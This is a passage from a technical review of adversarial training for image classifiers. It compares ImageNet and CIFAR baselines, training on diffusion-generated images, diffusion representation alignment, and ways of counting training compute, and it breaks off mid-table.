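The 20-point gap between ResNet-101 and Swin-L reflects differences in size and training as well as architecture. Swin-L has more than four times as many parameters and was trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule with SGD. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L make a much fairer comparison because they are almost the same size and were trained with similar recipes. They differ by 2.2 points here and by 1.1 points on RobustBench's 5,000 images. Among large modern networks, the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network seems to matter little under ℓ∞.

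The training recipe matters more than model size. The Swin-B in Mao and colleagues' EasyRobust library, trained for 300 epochs with light augmentation, has 47.42% robust accuracy. The ARES Swin-B, trained for the same number of epochs, has 56.16%, nearly 9 points more. Going from the ARES Swin-B to the larger Swin-L adds another 3.4 points. The EasyRobust comparison doesn't show which part of the ARES recipe helped, because the two recipes may differ in initialisation, attack and weight averaging as well as augmentation.

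The ARES results also complicate Debenedetti and colleagues' advice to avoid strong augmentation, because ARES uses it and gets better results. One likely explanation is that Debenedetti and colleagues trained from scratch for only 100 epochs, while the ARES recipe uses either 300 epochs or a pretrained start, which gives the network longer to learn from distorted images. None of these comparisons varies augmentation and training length separately, so a developer who uses a new schedule should try both light and strong augmentation.

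### AdvXL and web-scale data

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) scales adversarial training much further with AdvXL, a method that trains very large vision transformers on web-scale image collections. To save compute, AdvXL does most of the training on small images and then briefly refines the network on full-size ones.

Smaller images save computation because they have fewer patches. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and a 112 × 112 image has 49, so every attack step and weight update on the smaller image takes about a quarter of the computation. If nine tenths of the training images were small, the run would take about a third of the computation needed for the same number of full-size images. The short final stage is necessary because the network has to withstand attacks at the resolution used for testing.

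AdvXL's reported robust accuracy on ImageNet is well above that of the leading RobustBench entries. This result is important evidence that adversarial training keeps improving at large scale, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the model, the data or the two-stage schedule. AdvXL is also a poor direct baseline for a method that uses only ImageNet-1K.

More data doesn't automatically make a network robust, even to ordinary image damage. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, the base-size SigLIP model trained on 22 billion images had an error rate of 37.5%, compared with 17.4% for a Swin-L trained on 1.2 million. These models also differ in size and training objective, and corruption is a different test from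 an ℓ∞ attack. Still, the comparison is a reason not to credit AdvXL's result to dataset size alone.

### The present ImageNet ranking

In the ImageNet table kept by Croce and colleagues, the ARES Swin-L is second, just below the first entry's 59.68%, and the ARES ConvNeXt-L is fifth. More recent work has not changed the top of the table among models of ordinary size. Huang and colleagues' 2026 models, whose training adds generated images and features from a diffusion model, score below 57%.

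The top of the table also contains fewer independent results than it seems to. Reznik and colleagues examined the 24 highest-ranked models in February 2025 and excluded seven because of their links to ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Four were ARES models in those two families, and the other three were built on ARES weights. A new method that starts from an ARES checkpoint therefore needs that checkpoint as its main baseline, because most of the method's robustness may come from the checkpoint.

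Several strong results are missing from the RobustBench leaderboard, including AdvXL, the most important omission for ImageNet, and the ARES ViT-B/16. The leaderboard also appears to change slowly. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, RobustBench's code received no updates between 31 March and the end of August 2025. Anyone claiming an ImageNet record should search recent papers as well as the leaderboard, and run AutoAttack on any released weights using the same 5,000 images.

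### Vision transformers overtake WideResNets on CIFAR

Transformers took longer to catch up on small images. Debenedetti and colleagues trained XCiT-L12 adversarially on ImageNet at 8/255 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It reached 57.58% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 57.14% of a WRN-70-16 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and its clean accuracy was 6.4 points higher. But WideResNets trained with large sets of generated images were already far more robust than both.

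In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported that vision transformers (ViTs) could be more robust than WideResNets with the same generated images. They used ViTs with patches of 2 × 2 pixels, so that a CIFAR image still gave 256 patches, and trained them with ten-step TRADES.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
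|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

*Accuracy in % on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. All five networks used the same 50 million generated images.*

ViT-L/2 finishes 4.28 points ahead of the WRN-70-16, but its lead after 2,000 epochs is only 1.48 points. The other 2.80 come from training the transformer for 10,000 epochs, five times as long. Wu and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 for that long, so the table can't show how much it would have gained. The best available check is the WRN-94-16 at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which also trained for much longer and used better generated images. It reaches 73.71%, 1.26 points less than the long ViT-L/2 run. This suggests that transformers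 have an advantage, but one much smaller than 4.28 points.

ViT-B/2's lead at 2,000 epochs is less certain. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3 for TRADES after comparing the AutoAttack accuracy of several values. With β = 5, which they say worked best for WideResNets, ViT-B/2 scores 70.98%, and its lead over the WRN-70-16 shrinks from 0.62 to 0.29 percentage points. ViT-B/2 does need fewer FLOPs per image, 21.85 billion compared with 38.81 billion.

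Wu and colleagues also checked whether their choice of optimiser, Lion, explained the result. Lion raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by only 0.11 points over the published SGD figure, but the ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with SGD. An evaluator should therefore choose the optimiser separately for each architecture.

The result partly carries over to CIFAR-100. After 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 has 42.74% robust accuracy and the WRN-70-16 has 42.67%, a difference of 7 images. ViT-L/2 reaches 44.07% after 6,000 epochs and has 7.2 points more clean accuracy than the WRN-70-16. Transformers also depend heavily on the generated images. In a shorter test on CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained without them and 73.77% when they made up 90% of the training data.

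The long baseline run, 10,000 epochs of ViT-L/2, takes about 16 times as long as 2,000 epochs of ViT-B/2 on the same hardware, based on Wu and colleagues' measured speeds.

### Which baseline fits which training budget

A few GPU-days are not enough for a full ImageNet run. A developer with this budget can compare training methods on 100 classes, with N-FGSM as a baseline, as long as the paper makes no claims about architectures or ImageNet-1K. A released ResNet-50 is useful at this budget for comparison with older papers, but beating its 35% proves very little today.

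ConvNeXt-T with the light recipe is the best baseline for a study of small networks on the full dataset, with 44.44% robust accuracy and 29 million parameters. As a rough guide to the computation involved, training the similar-sized XCiT-S12 took 19.5 hours on a 64-core TPUv4 system. A paper proposing a new architecture should retrain ConvNeXt-T on the same data and tune both networks equally, because using one recipe for both can reverse their ranking.

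Adversarially training a Swin-B from a pretrained checkpoint with three-step PGD for 100 epochs takes a week on eight V100 GPUs. The resulting model is the most useful baseline for a new loss or training attack because its robust accuracy, about 56%, is close to the best published results and it is still practical to retrain. The baseline and the new method should start from the same checkpoint. If the new method needs more passes per image, the baseline should get extra epochs to match.

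The ARES Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the right baselines for developers who can train a network with about 200 million parameters for 300 epochs. Developers can download both and test them on the same images without training them. AdvXL is the right comparison for work that uses web-scale data, if the paper also reports how many images each model processed during training and at what resolution.

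## Training on generated images

CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per class, and an adversarially trained network soon overfits them. Developers can add images from a generative model, a network trained to produce new pictures that resemble its training set. This raises robust accuracy on CIFAR far more than any choice of training loss does, and the top RobustBench models for CIFAR use it. The evidence on ImageNet is newer and much more limited.

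### From generator to training batch

Most current work follows the recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). They train WideResNets with TRADES and a ten-step attack, and prepare the images in five stages.

The method starts with EDM, a diffusion model trained on the same images as the classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. On CIFAR, the generator is trained only on the 50,000 training photographs, so the leaderboard lists the method as using no extra data.

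Next the developer samples images class by class. EDM takes a label as input and produces an image of that class, so they can request equal numbers of each class and use the requested label for training. Images from a generator that can't do this need labels from an ordinary classifier, which makes mistakes. The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues used for labelling is 96.15% accurate on CIFAR-10 test images but only 80.47% accurate on CIFAR-100, so wrong labels are a bigger problem when there are many classes.

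The third stage is filtering. For a set of 1 million images, they generated 5 million, scored each one by the ordinary classifier's confidence, and kept the top 20% in each class. Filtering removes images that don't resemble their class, but it also favours images that are easy to classify. For sets larger than 1 million, they kept every generated image.

Then they mix real and generated images in every batch at a fixed ratio. With 1 million generated images, 30% of each batch is real. An epoch on CIFAR has 50,000 images (15,000 real and 35,000 generated), so it takes no more computation than before. Wang and colleagues tried ratios from all generated to all real, and 30% real gave the best clean and robust accuracy. Generated images alone worked better than real ones alone. For larger sets they lowered the real share to 20%, but with 5 million images this gained only 0.05 to 0.20 points.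 The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.12 points, so even the largest gain was hardly more than that.

Finally, they train for longer, which helps only with generated images. With 20 million of them, a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. A 400-epoch run with 1 million generated images uses each of them about 14 times and each real photograph 120 times. A 2,000-epoch run with 50 million uses each generated image 1.6 times on average and each real one 400 times.

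Other settings need retuning when training includes generated images. None of the five stronger augmentations that Wang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, including CutMix and AutoAugment, improved on simple cropping and flipping. Raising β in TRADES from 5 to 8 lowered clean accuracy from 91.12% to 90.25% and didn't raise robust accuracy. A developer who adds generated images to an old baseline without changing anything else may therefore underrate that baseline.

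### From outside photographs to better generators

Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that unlabelled real photographs from outside the training set improve robustness. Suitable outside images aren't always available, so two papers from 2021 replaced them with samples from DDPM, an early diffusion model. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used 1 million generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used up to 100 million. Wang and colleagues later generated images with EDM instead and kept most of Rebuffi's training code.

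| Added training images | Epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 200 | 57.14 | 30.03 |
| Outside photographs, best model before EDM | | 66.58 | 36.88 |
| 1 million from DDPM | 800 | 64.20 | 34.64 |
| 100 million from DDPM | 2,000 | 66.11 | |
| 1 million from EDM | 400 | 65.54 | 38.69 |
| 50 million from EDM | 2,000 | 70.69 | 42.67 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in % for a WRN-70-16 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, as listed by Wang and colleagues.*

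Images from DDPM were slightly less useful than real photographs, but those from EDM were more useful. On CIFAR-100, 1 million EDM images beat 1 million DDPM images by 4.05 points in half as many epochs, compared with 1.34 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, most of the later gain came from using more images and training for longer.

Sehwag and colleagues obtained similar results in 2022 with a smaller network, a WRN-34-10. They reached 60.60% on CIFAR-10 and 31.20% on CIFAR-100, compared with 56.17% and 28.86% for AWP without generated images.

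### Image quality, labels and quantity

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image-recognition network, and a lower FID is better. Wang and colleagues generated sets of 1 million CIFAR-10 images that differed in quality by changing the generator and the number of denoising steps, then trained a WRN-28-10 on each set for 400 epochs.

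| Source of the generated images | FID | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | | 84.55 | 54.37 |
| Class-conditional EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 |
| Older unconditional model, original sampler | 10.06 | 86.97 | 60.53 |
| Older unconditional model, EDM's sampler | 2.98 | 88.09 | 61.46 |
| Unconditional EDM, 20 steps | 1.96 | 89.76 | 62.45 |
| Class-conditional EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 |
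| Class-conditional EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 |

*Accuracy in % on CIFAR-10; robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at 8/255.*

Even the poor images from five sampling steps add 3.4 points, bringing robust accuracy to 57.78%. Better images add another 5.6 points, so quality matters. The gains shrink once the FID is near 2, and between 15 and 40 sampling steps robust accuracy varies only from 63.03% to 63.35%. The 57.78% is slightly odd, because the same network scores 57.33% under 40-step PGD, which should be the weaker attack.

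A better FID doesn't always mean better training images. Class-conditional EDM with 10 steps has a worse FID than unconditional EDM with 20 steps, but training on its images gives 0.36 points more robust accuracy and 1.2 points more clean accuracy, probably because the labels are more reliable. A developer who chooses a generator by FID alone could miss the better option, especially on CIFAR-100, where an ordinary classifier would mislabel many more images.

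The same comparison shows that differences in training other than the generator probably account for some of Wang and colleagues' gain over earlier work. With a WRN-28-10, 1 million images and 800 epochs, they report 63.96%, which is 3.2 points above Rebuffi and colleagues' 60.73%. But images from the older model with an FID of 2.98, close to DDPM's 3.28, gave 61.46% in half the epochs.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of images, again on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 and 400 epochs:

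| Generated images | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in %.*

Robust accuracy barely rises beyond 500,000 to 1 million generated images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but the length of the run also matters. A 400-epoch run uses only 14 million generated images, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how useful very large sets are in longer runs.

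### Why generated images help

The best-supported explanation for why generated images help is that they reduce robust overfitting. In the last table, robust accuracy without generated images peaks at epoch 91 of 400, then falls by 9 points. With 500,000 or more generated images, the decline disappears and the best checkpoint comes at the very end. Early stopping already recovers those 9 points, but generated images also raise the peak from 54.37% to 64.53%, because the network can keep learning from attacked images for the whole run instead of memorising them.

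Wider coverage would explain why the network learns something new from the additional images. Gowal and colleagues compared several generators by measuring the distance between each generator's samples and CIFAR-10's test images in a recognition network's feature space. DDPM's samples covered the real distribution most closely, and their best result also used DDPM. They also tried crude images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to the training data. These raised robust accuracy by only 0.93 points on a WRN-28-10, so random variety helps a little, but most of the benefit requires realistic images.

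Rebuffi and colleagues give three jointly sufficient conditions for generated data to help. The ordinary classifier that supplies the labels must be accurate enough, the generator must rarely produce images that fool that classifier, and it must produce realistic images often enough. These conditions explain why even imperfect generators are useful, since they don't require the generator to provide information beyond what is in the training set.

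The third possibility is that generated images are easier to classify than photographs and so give the network a clearer signal. Huang and colleagues found indirect evidence for this on CIFAR-10. To keep 99% of its clean accuracy, a WRN-28-10 needed the 14 most important directions in its internal features after ordinary adversarial training, but only 11 after adversarial training with generated images, as one might expect if the generated classes are simpler. The difference is small, and it doesn't show that simplicity causes the gain in robustness.

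Training on 5 million unfiltered generated images gave slightly better results than training on 1 million filtered for high confidence. Filtering would probably matter if generated images helped mainly because they are easy to classify, so this result is some evidence against that explanation. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because the unfiltered set also had five times as many images.

Huang and colleagues also suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works. The FID results only partly support this, since poor images help but good ones help far more, at least on CIFAR-10.

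### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

Huang and colleagues also use the diffusion model as a source of features. The model has to represent what is in an image to remove noise from it. They found that its features are less sensitive to small attacks than an ordinary classifier's and more varied than an adversarially trained classifier's.

Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), adds a term to the adversarial training loss. For each training image:

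1. Add a little noise to the unattacked image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model, and average a middle layer's activations over all positions. This gives a feature vector $h$.
2. Pass the attacked image $x'$ through the classifier and take its features $f(x')$, just before the final classification layer.
3. Convert these features with a small trainable network $g$, so that the two vectors have the same length, and compare their directions.

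The full loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda \cos\big(g(f(x')),\,h\big), \qquad \lambda = 1.2 .$$

The loss falls by 1.2 if the two vectors point in the same direction, where the cosine is 1, and the term is zero if they are at right angles. The classifier therefore learns to extract from an attacked image the features that the diffusion model extracts from the clean one. The developer discards $g$ and the diffusion model after training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as one trained without them. Training takes about 4% longer on CIFAR and 13% longer on ImageNet.

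On CIFAR-10, the gain from alignment shrinks as the generated set grows:

| Network and generated images | Clean, without → with alignment | Robust, without → with alignment | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, none | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 | 2.44 |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million | 91.12 → 92.32 | 63.35 → 64.09 | 0.74 |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million | 92.44 → 93.17 | 67.31 → 67.86 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/2, 50 million | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 | 0.72 |

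*AutoAttack accuracy in % at 8/255. Both runs in each row have the same number of epochs.*

Huang and colleagues call alignment and generated data complementary, and the combination is better in every row. But generated images already seem to provide much of the benefit that alignment gives a network trained only on photographs. On CIFAR-100 with 1 million generated images, alignment adds 0.55 points for a WRN-28-10 and 0.91 for a ViT-B/2.

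Their control experiments suggest that the features have to come from a generative model. When they trained the same diffusion encoder as a classifier of noisy images and used it as the target, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% without alignment. Features from three pretrained vision models (DINOv3, MAE and CLIP) were worse still, and ImageNet training collapsed within a few epochs even at a much smaller λ. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator that they didn't adapt to CIFAR, gave 63.60%, about a third of the gain from EDM.

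### Generated images on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues generated 4 million images with the diffusion model LightningDiT. They trained a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16 with and without these images, and with and without alignment.

| Model and training | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, real images only | 71.91 | 49.40 | 40.01 |
| with alignment | 74.53 | 51.77 | 44.65 |
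| with generated images | 74.40 | 54.34 | 43.54 |
| with both | 76.30 | 56.42 | 47.64 |
| ViT-B/16, real images only | 73.75 | 51.62 | 53.26 |
| with alignment | 76.23 | 52.95 | 55.41 |
| with generated images | 74.67 | 54.88 | 50.75 |
| with both | 76.86 | 55.53 | 55.81 |

*Accuracy in % under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.*

Generated images raise ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet by 4.94 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 for ViT-B/16. These gains are similar in size to the 5.5 points that 200,000 generated images (four per photograph) added on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet training set has only about three generated images per photograph, compared with 1,000 in Wang and colleagues' largest CIFAR runs. This experiment does not show whether 100 million images would help ImageNet models much more.

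Without alignment, generated images lower the ViT-B/16's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 53.26% to 50.75%, while the ConvNeXt-B's rises by 3.5 points. The cause of the fall is unknown, but training randomness is an unlikely explanation because the standard deviations over the three runs are 0.23 and 1.03 points. A developer who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have missed the fall and reported an improvement. Adding alignment raises the ViT-B/16's ℓ2 accuracy to 55.81%.

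These comparisons are fair only if the models trained for equally long, which is likely but unconfirmed. Huang and colleagues state in their appendix that all the ImageNet models trained for 100 epochs, but they don't give the mixing ratio or the number of images in an epoch. An epoch was probably the size of the real training set, because they say they mainly follow Wang and colleagues, who keep it at that size, and they quote a single figure of about 20 minutes per epoch for their ImageNet runs. If an epoch instead covered every real and generated image, the models trained with generated data would have processed about four times as many images as the others.

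A bigger doubt is whether the baseline was strong enough. Huang and colleagues' best model has 56.42%, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin-B, a network of similar size, reached 56.12% in 100 epochs of three-step PGD training without generated images. Generated images clearly improved Huang and colleagues' recipe, but they may add less to a stronger one. Repeating the experiment with the ARES recipe would test this.

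Both of their models also start from DINOv3, which was pretrained on a very large set of images outside ImageNet. When Huang and colleagues trained the ViT-B/16 from random weights instead, it reached 48.06% without alignment and 50.24% with it. Starting from DINOv3 therefore helps more than alignment does.

### Outside data and the cost of the generator

A generator trained on outside images brings information from them into the classifier, even if the classifier never sees those images. Wang and colleagues' results for a WRN-28-10 on Tiny-ImageNet show how much this can matter:

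| Generated images | Generator trained on | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.56 | 21.56 |
| 1 million from EDM | Tiny-ImageNet | 53.62 | 23.40 |
| 1 million from DDPM | ImageNet | 60.95 | 26.66 |
| 1 million from EDM | ImageNet | 65.19 | 31.30 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in % at 8/255.*

A generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet's photographs adds 1.84 points, while one trained on ImageNet adds 9.74. Most of the larger gain therefore comes from the additional real photographs of the same classes used to train the generator. Wang and colleagues disclose this and compare the last row with the DDPM result, which had the same advantage. Comparing 31.30% with methods trained only on Tiny-ImageNet would be misleading. Because Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, an evaluator should also check that the generator was not trained on any Tiny-ImageNet test photographs.

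Outside data can also enter through the filter that selects generated images. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) trained their generators only on the benchmark's own training images, but discarded the worst 20% of the generated images using a classifier pretrained on 940 million outside photographs. Their work concerns certified robustness, but the same could happen in adversarial training. Outside data probably has a much smaller effect through the filter than through the generator, since a filter can only choose among images that already exist. A paper that claims to use no extra data should still state what data the generator, labeller and filter were trained on.

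The computation spent on generation is easy to overlook as well. Wang and colleagues stress that their method adds no training time per epoch, which is true but leaves out the time needed to make the images. They report that sampling 5 million CIFAR images with 20 steps takes 10.92 hours on four A100 GPUs, and that an epoch of WRN-28-10 training takes 3.45 minutes on the same hardware with large batches. From these figures:

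| Run | Sampling (GPU-hours) | Adversarial training (GPU-hours) | Sampling relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 1 million kept from 5 million, 400 epochs | 44 | 92 | 47% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million, 2,400 epochs | 175 | 552 | 32% |
| WRN-28-10, 50 million, 1,600 epochs | 437 | 368 | 119% |
| WRN-70-16, 50 million, 2,000 epochs | 437 | 2,648 | 16% |

*The first run used smaller batches, so its real training time may differ.*

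In the third run, generating the images takes longer than training the classifier. These totals also leave out training the generator, which Wang and colleagues avoided on CIFAR-10 by downloading an existing one. They have released their images, so developers working on CIFAR can skip both steps, but anyone working on a new dataset has to train a generator and generate the images.

### Whether generated images inflate the test score

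Pan and Yao ban generated data from the FastAT Benchmark. One of their reasons is that very large generated sets may blur the boundary between training and test data and bias robustness estimates upwards. They don't test this in the benchmark paper, but cite *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper they wrote with two colleagues.

Pan and colleagues report that generated sets contain images more similar to the test images than the original training set does, and that the test images with the closest matches benefit most from generated data. They also report that training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them. They conclude that models effectively train on near-duplicates of the test images, and that leaderboards may therefore overstate how well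 robustness generalises.

The first finding would be expected even without bias, because a larger sample from the same distribution will contain closer matches to any given image. If image features varied along 20 independent directions, for example, going from 50,000 to 50 million images would bring the nearest match about 29% closer, even if the generator had never seen the test set. A newly collected test set would have equally close matches. If the generator, labeller and filter learned only from training images, the generated set can't contain information about the particular test photographs that isn't already in the training set.

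The second finding is also consistent with ordinary learning, since a classifier should improve most on images that resemble its training data. That improvement holds for future images as long as they come from the same distribution.

The third is more striking, but it depends on picking the training images closest to the test images. This gives the model information that no normal training run has, so the model's success doesn't show that the full set is biased. The right comparison is with 1% chosen without looking at the test set, and Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs give a rough idea of the result. With no selection based on the test images, 500,000 images (1% of 50 million) gave 62.76% robust accuracy, compared with 64.53% for all 50 million.

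The evidence therefore doesn't establish that generated data inflates robust accuracy on CIFAR. Inflation is a much more serious concern when a generator has trained on outside data that might include test photographs, as could happen on Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao's better reason for their ban is that a benchmark of training algorithms should give every algorithm the same images.

A direct test of the bias claim would use new photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. If robust accuracy fell clearly further on the new photographs for models trained with generated images than for models trained without them, Pan and colleagues would be right.

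## Counting training cost and comparing methods at equal cost

Large sets of generated images let adversarial training run for thousands of epochs, so two neighbouring models in a results table can differ tenfold or more in training compute. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that none of the popular robustness benchmarks took this compute into account. Pan and Yao now report GPU time and memory alongside robust accuracy, but only for small networks trained without generated images. For most other models, the evaluator has to work out the compute from the training details.

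### The cost of one training run

A usable estimate needs three numbers from the paper and a few additions:

$$C = S\,(K+1)\,c \;+\; C_{\text{extra}} \;+\; C_{\text{generation}} \;+\; C_{\text{pretraining}} .$$

$S$ is the number of images the network processes during training, counting repeats. $K$ is the number of attack steps, and $c$ is the cost of one forward-backward pass on one image. $C_{\text{extra}}$ is the cost of anything else the method computes, and the last two terms are the costs of generating images and pretraining the network.

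The factor $K+1$ treats all passes as equal, which is slightly wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations more carefully. Write $f$ for the cost of a forward pass. Ordinary training costs about $3f$ per image, because the backward pass for a weight update costs about twice as much as a forward pass. An attack step needs only the pixel gradient, so its backward pass costs about $f$. For TRADES with ten attack steps, the total is:

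| Part of the training step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, each forward and backward | $20f$ |
| Clean prediction that the attack tries to move away from | $f$ |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images for the loss | $2f$ |
| Backward pass through both images for the weight update | $4f$ |
| Total | $27f$ |

This is nine times the compute of ordinary training. By the same count, plain PGD training with ten steps takes $23f$, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training, while the simple formula gives 11 times.

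Measured training times are closer to $K+1$ than to the operation count. Shafahi and colleagues' seven-step training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 8 from $K+1$ and 5.7 from the operation count. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' three-step training took 3.9 times as long, compared with 4 from $K+1$ and 3 from the operation count. $K+1$ is good enough for a quick estimate of time, but a comparison in FLOPs should use the operation count, especially if the methods have different losses or numbers of steps.

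The extra term can be small or large. Huang and colleagues' alignment with a diffusion model adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR. They also adversarially fine-tuned the diffusion model's encoder as the classifier. This took 1.35 times as long per epoch, and the resulting classifier was less robust than a WRN-34-10 trained with alignment.

The compute used to generate images is harder to account for because many training runs can share the same images. Debenedetti and colleagues leave it out for this reason, and because they consider it negligible next to training. Sharing is a good reason, but the compute isn't always negligible. Wang and colleagues' 50 million images took 437 GPU-hours, which is about 44 per run if ten runs share them. Papers should therefore report generation compute separately and let readers decide how to divide it.

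Pretraining should be counted too. Starting from a pretrained network cuts the ARES recipe for ImageNet from 1,200 passes per training image to 400, a factor of 3. But if the ordinary pretraining took 300 epochs, it added 300 passes per image, which brings the total to 700 and reduces the saving to a factor of 1.7. Someone who already has the checkpoint still saves a factor of 3.

### Epochs, FLOPs and GPU-hours

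An epoch normally means one pass through the training set. With generated images on CIFAR, it usually means 50,000 images, however large the generated set is. Bartoldson and colleagues state this convention and equate 5 million training images with 100 epochs and 100 million with 2,000. A reader who assumed that each epoch of Wang's training covered all 50 million generated images would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 1,000.

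Epoch counts also leave out the number of attack steps, network size and image resolution, so they are a fair unit for comparing methods only when all three are the same.

FLOPs include these factors and don't depend on the hardware, but researchers count them in different ways. Debenedetti and colleagues give 77.6 billion FLOPs for a forward pass through a WRN-70-16, while Wu and colleagues give 38.81 billion for the same network. The first figure is almost exactly twice the second, which suggests that the first group counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations and the second counts them as one. Debenedetti and colleagues also assume that every backward pass takes $2f$, so each attack step adds $3f$ to their totals and $2f$ to Bartoldson's. Mixing figures from different papers can therefore make identical runs appear to differ twofold in compute.

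FLOPs don't measure memory either. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the GELU activation needs about 1.5 times as much memory as ReLU, which can force a developer to use smaller batches or more GPUs.

GPU-hours are closest to what a developer pays, and they include data loading and other overheads that FLOP counts exclude. But they depend on the GPU and the code. Debenedetti and colleagues needed more than 16 days on four V100s for 400 epochs of ten-step TRADES on what appears to be a WRN-70-16 (they write "WideResNet-76-10", which isn't among the networks they list). That is over 3.8 GPU-hours per epoch, compared with 1.3 on the A100s that Wang and colleagues used.

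Larger networks also tend to use a GPU more efficiently. A WRN-70-16 needs 7.4 times as many FLOPs per image as a WRN-28-10, but an epoch took only about 5.8 times as long in Wang and colleagues' runs. Debenedetti and colleagues found that electricity use grew roughly as FLOPs to the power 0.95, so ten times the FLOPs would need about 8.9 times the electricity.

A paper can avoid most of these problems by reporting the number of images processed, the attack steps, the FLOPs per forward pass with the counting convention, and the GPU-hours with the GPU model. Readers can then convert between units.

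### From 200 epochs to 2,400

Suppose two developers train a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR with ten attack steps, one for 200 epochs and the other for 2,400. The first run processes 10 million images and the second processes 120 million. Everything else in the formula is the same, so the second run takes 12 times as much compute. Switching to a WRN-70-16 multiplies the compute per image by 7.4.

| Network | Epochs | Images processed | Forward-backward passes | FLOPs | Relative cost |
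|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 200 | 10 million | 110 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 120 million | 1,320 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| WRN-70-16 | 200 | 10 million | 110 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.4 |
| WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 100 million | 1,100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 74 |
| WRN-70-16 | 2,400 | 120 million | 1,320 million | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 89 |

*FLOPs assume TRADES at 27 forward passes per image, with the per-image figures from Debenedetti and colleagues. Image generation is not included.*

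The 2,400-epoch runs of the two networks use the same number of passes but different amounts of compute, so pass counts are only meaningful within a single architecture.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate training FLOPs as about 7,822 times the number of parameters times the number of images processed. The error was never more than 1% across more than 9,000 measurements from their runs. For a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 100 million images, the formula gives 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the same as in the table. The constant is large because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image and because training includes ten attack steps. The formula applies only to WideResNets trained on 32 × 32 images with ten-step TRADES.

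### A new method at 400 epochs and a baseline at 800

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results include a rare comparison of a new method with its baseline at two training lengths. All three runs use a WRN-28-10 and 1 million generated images.

| Training | Epochs | Cost in baseline epochs | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
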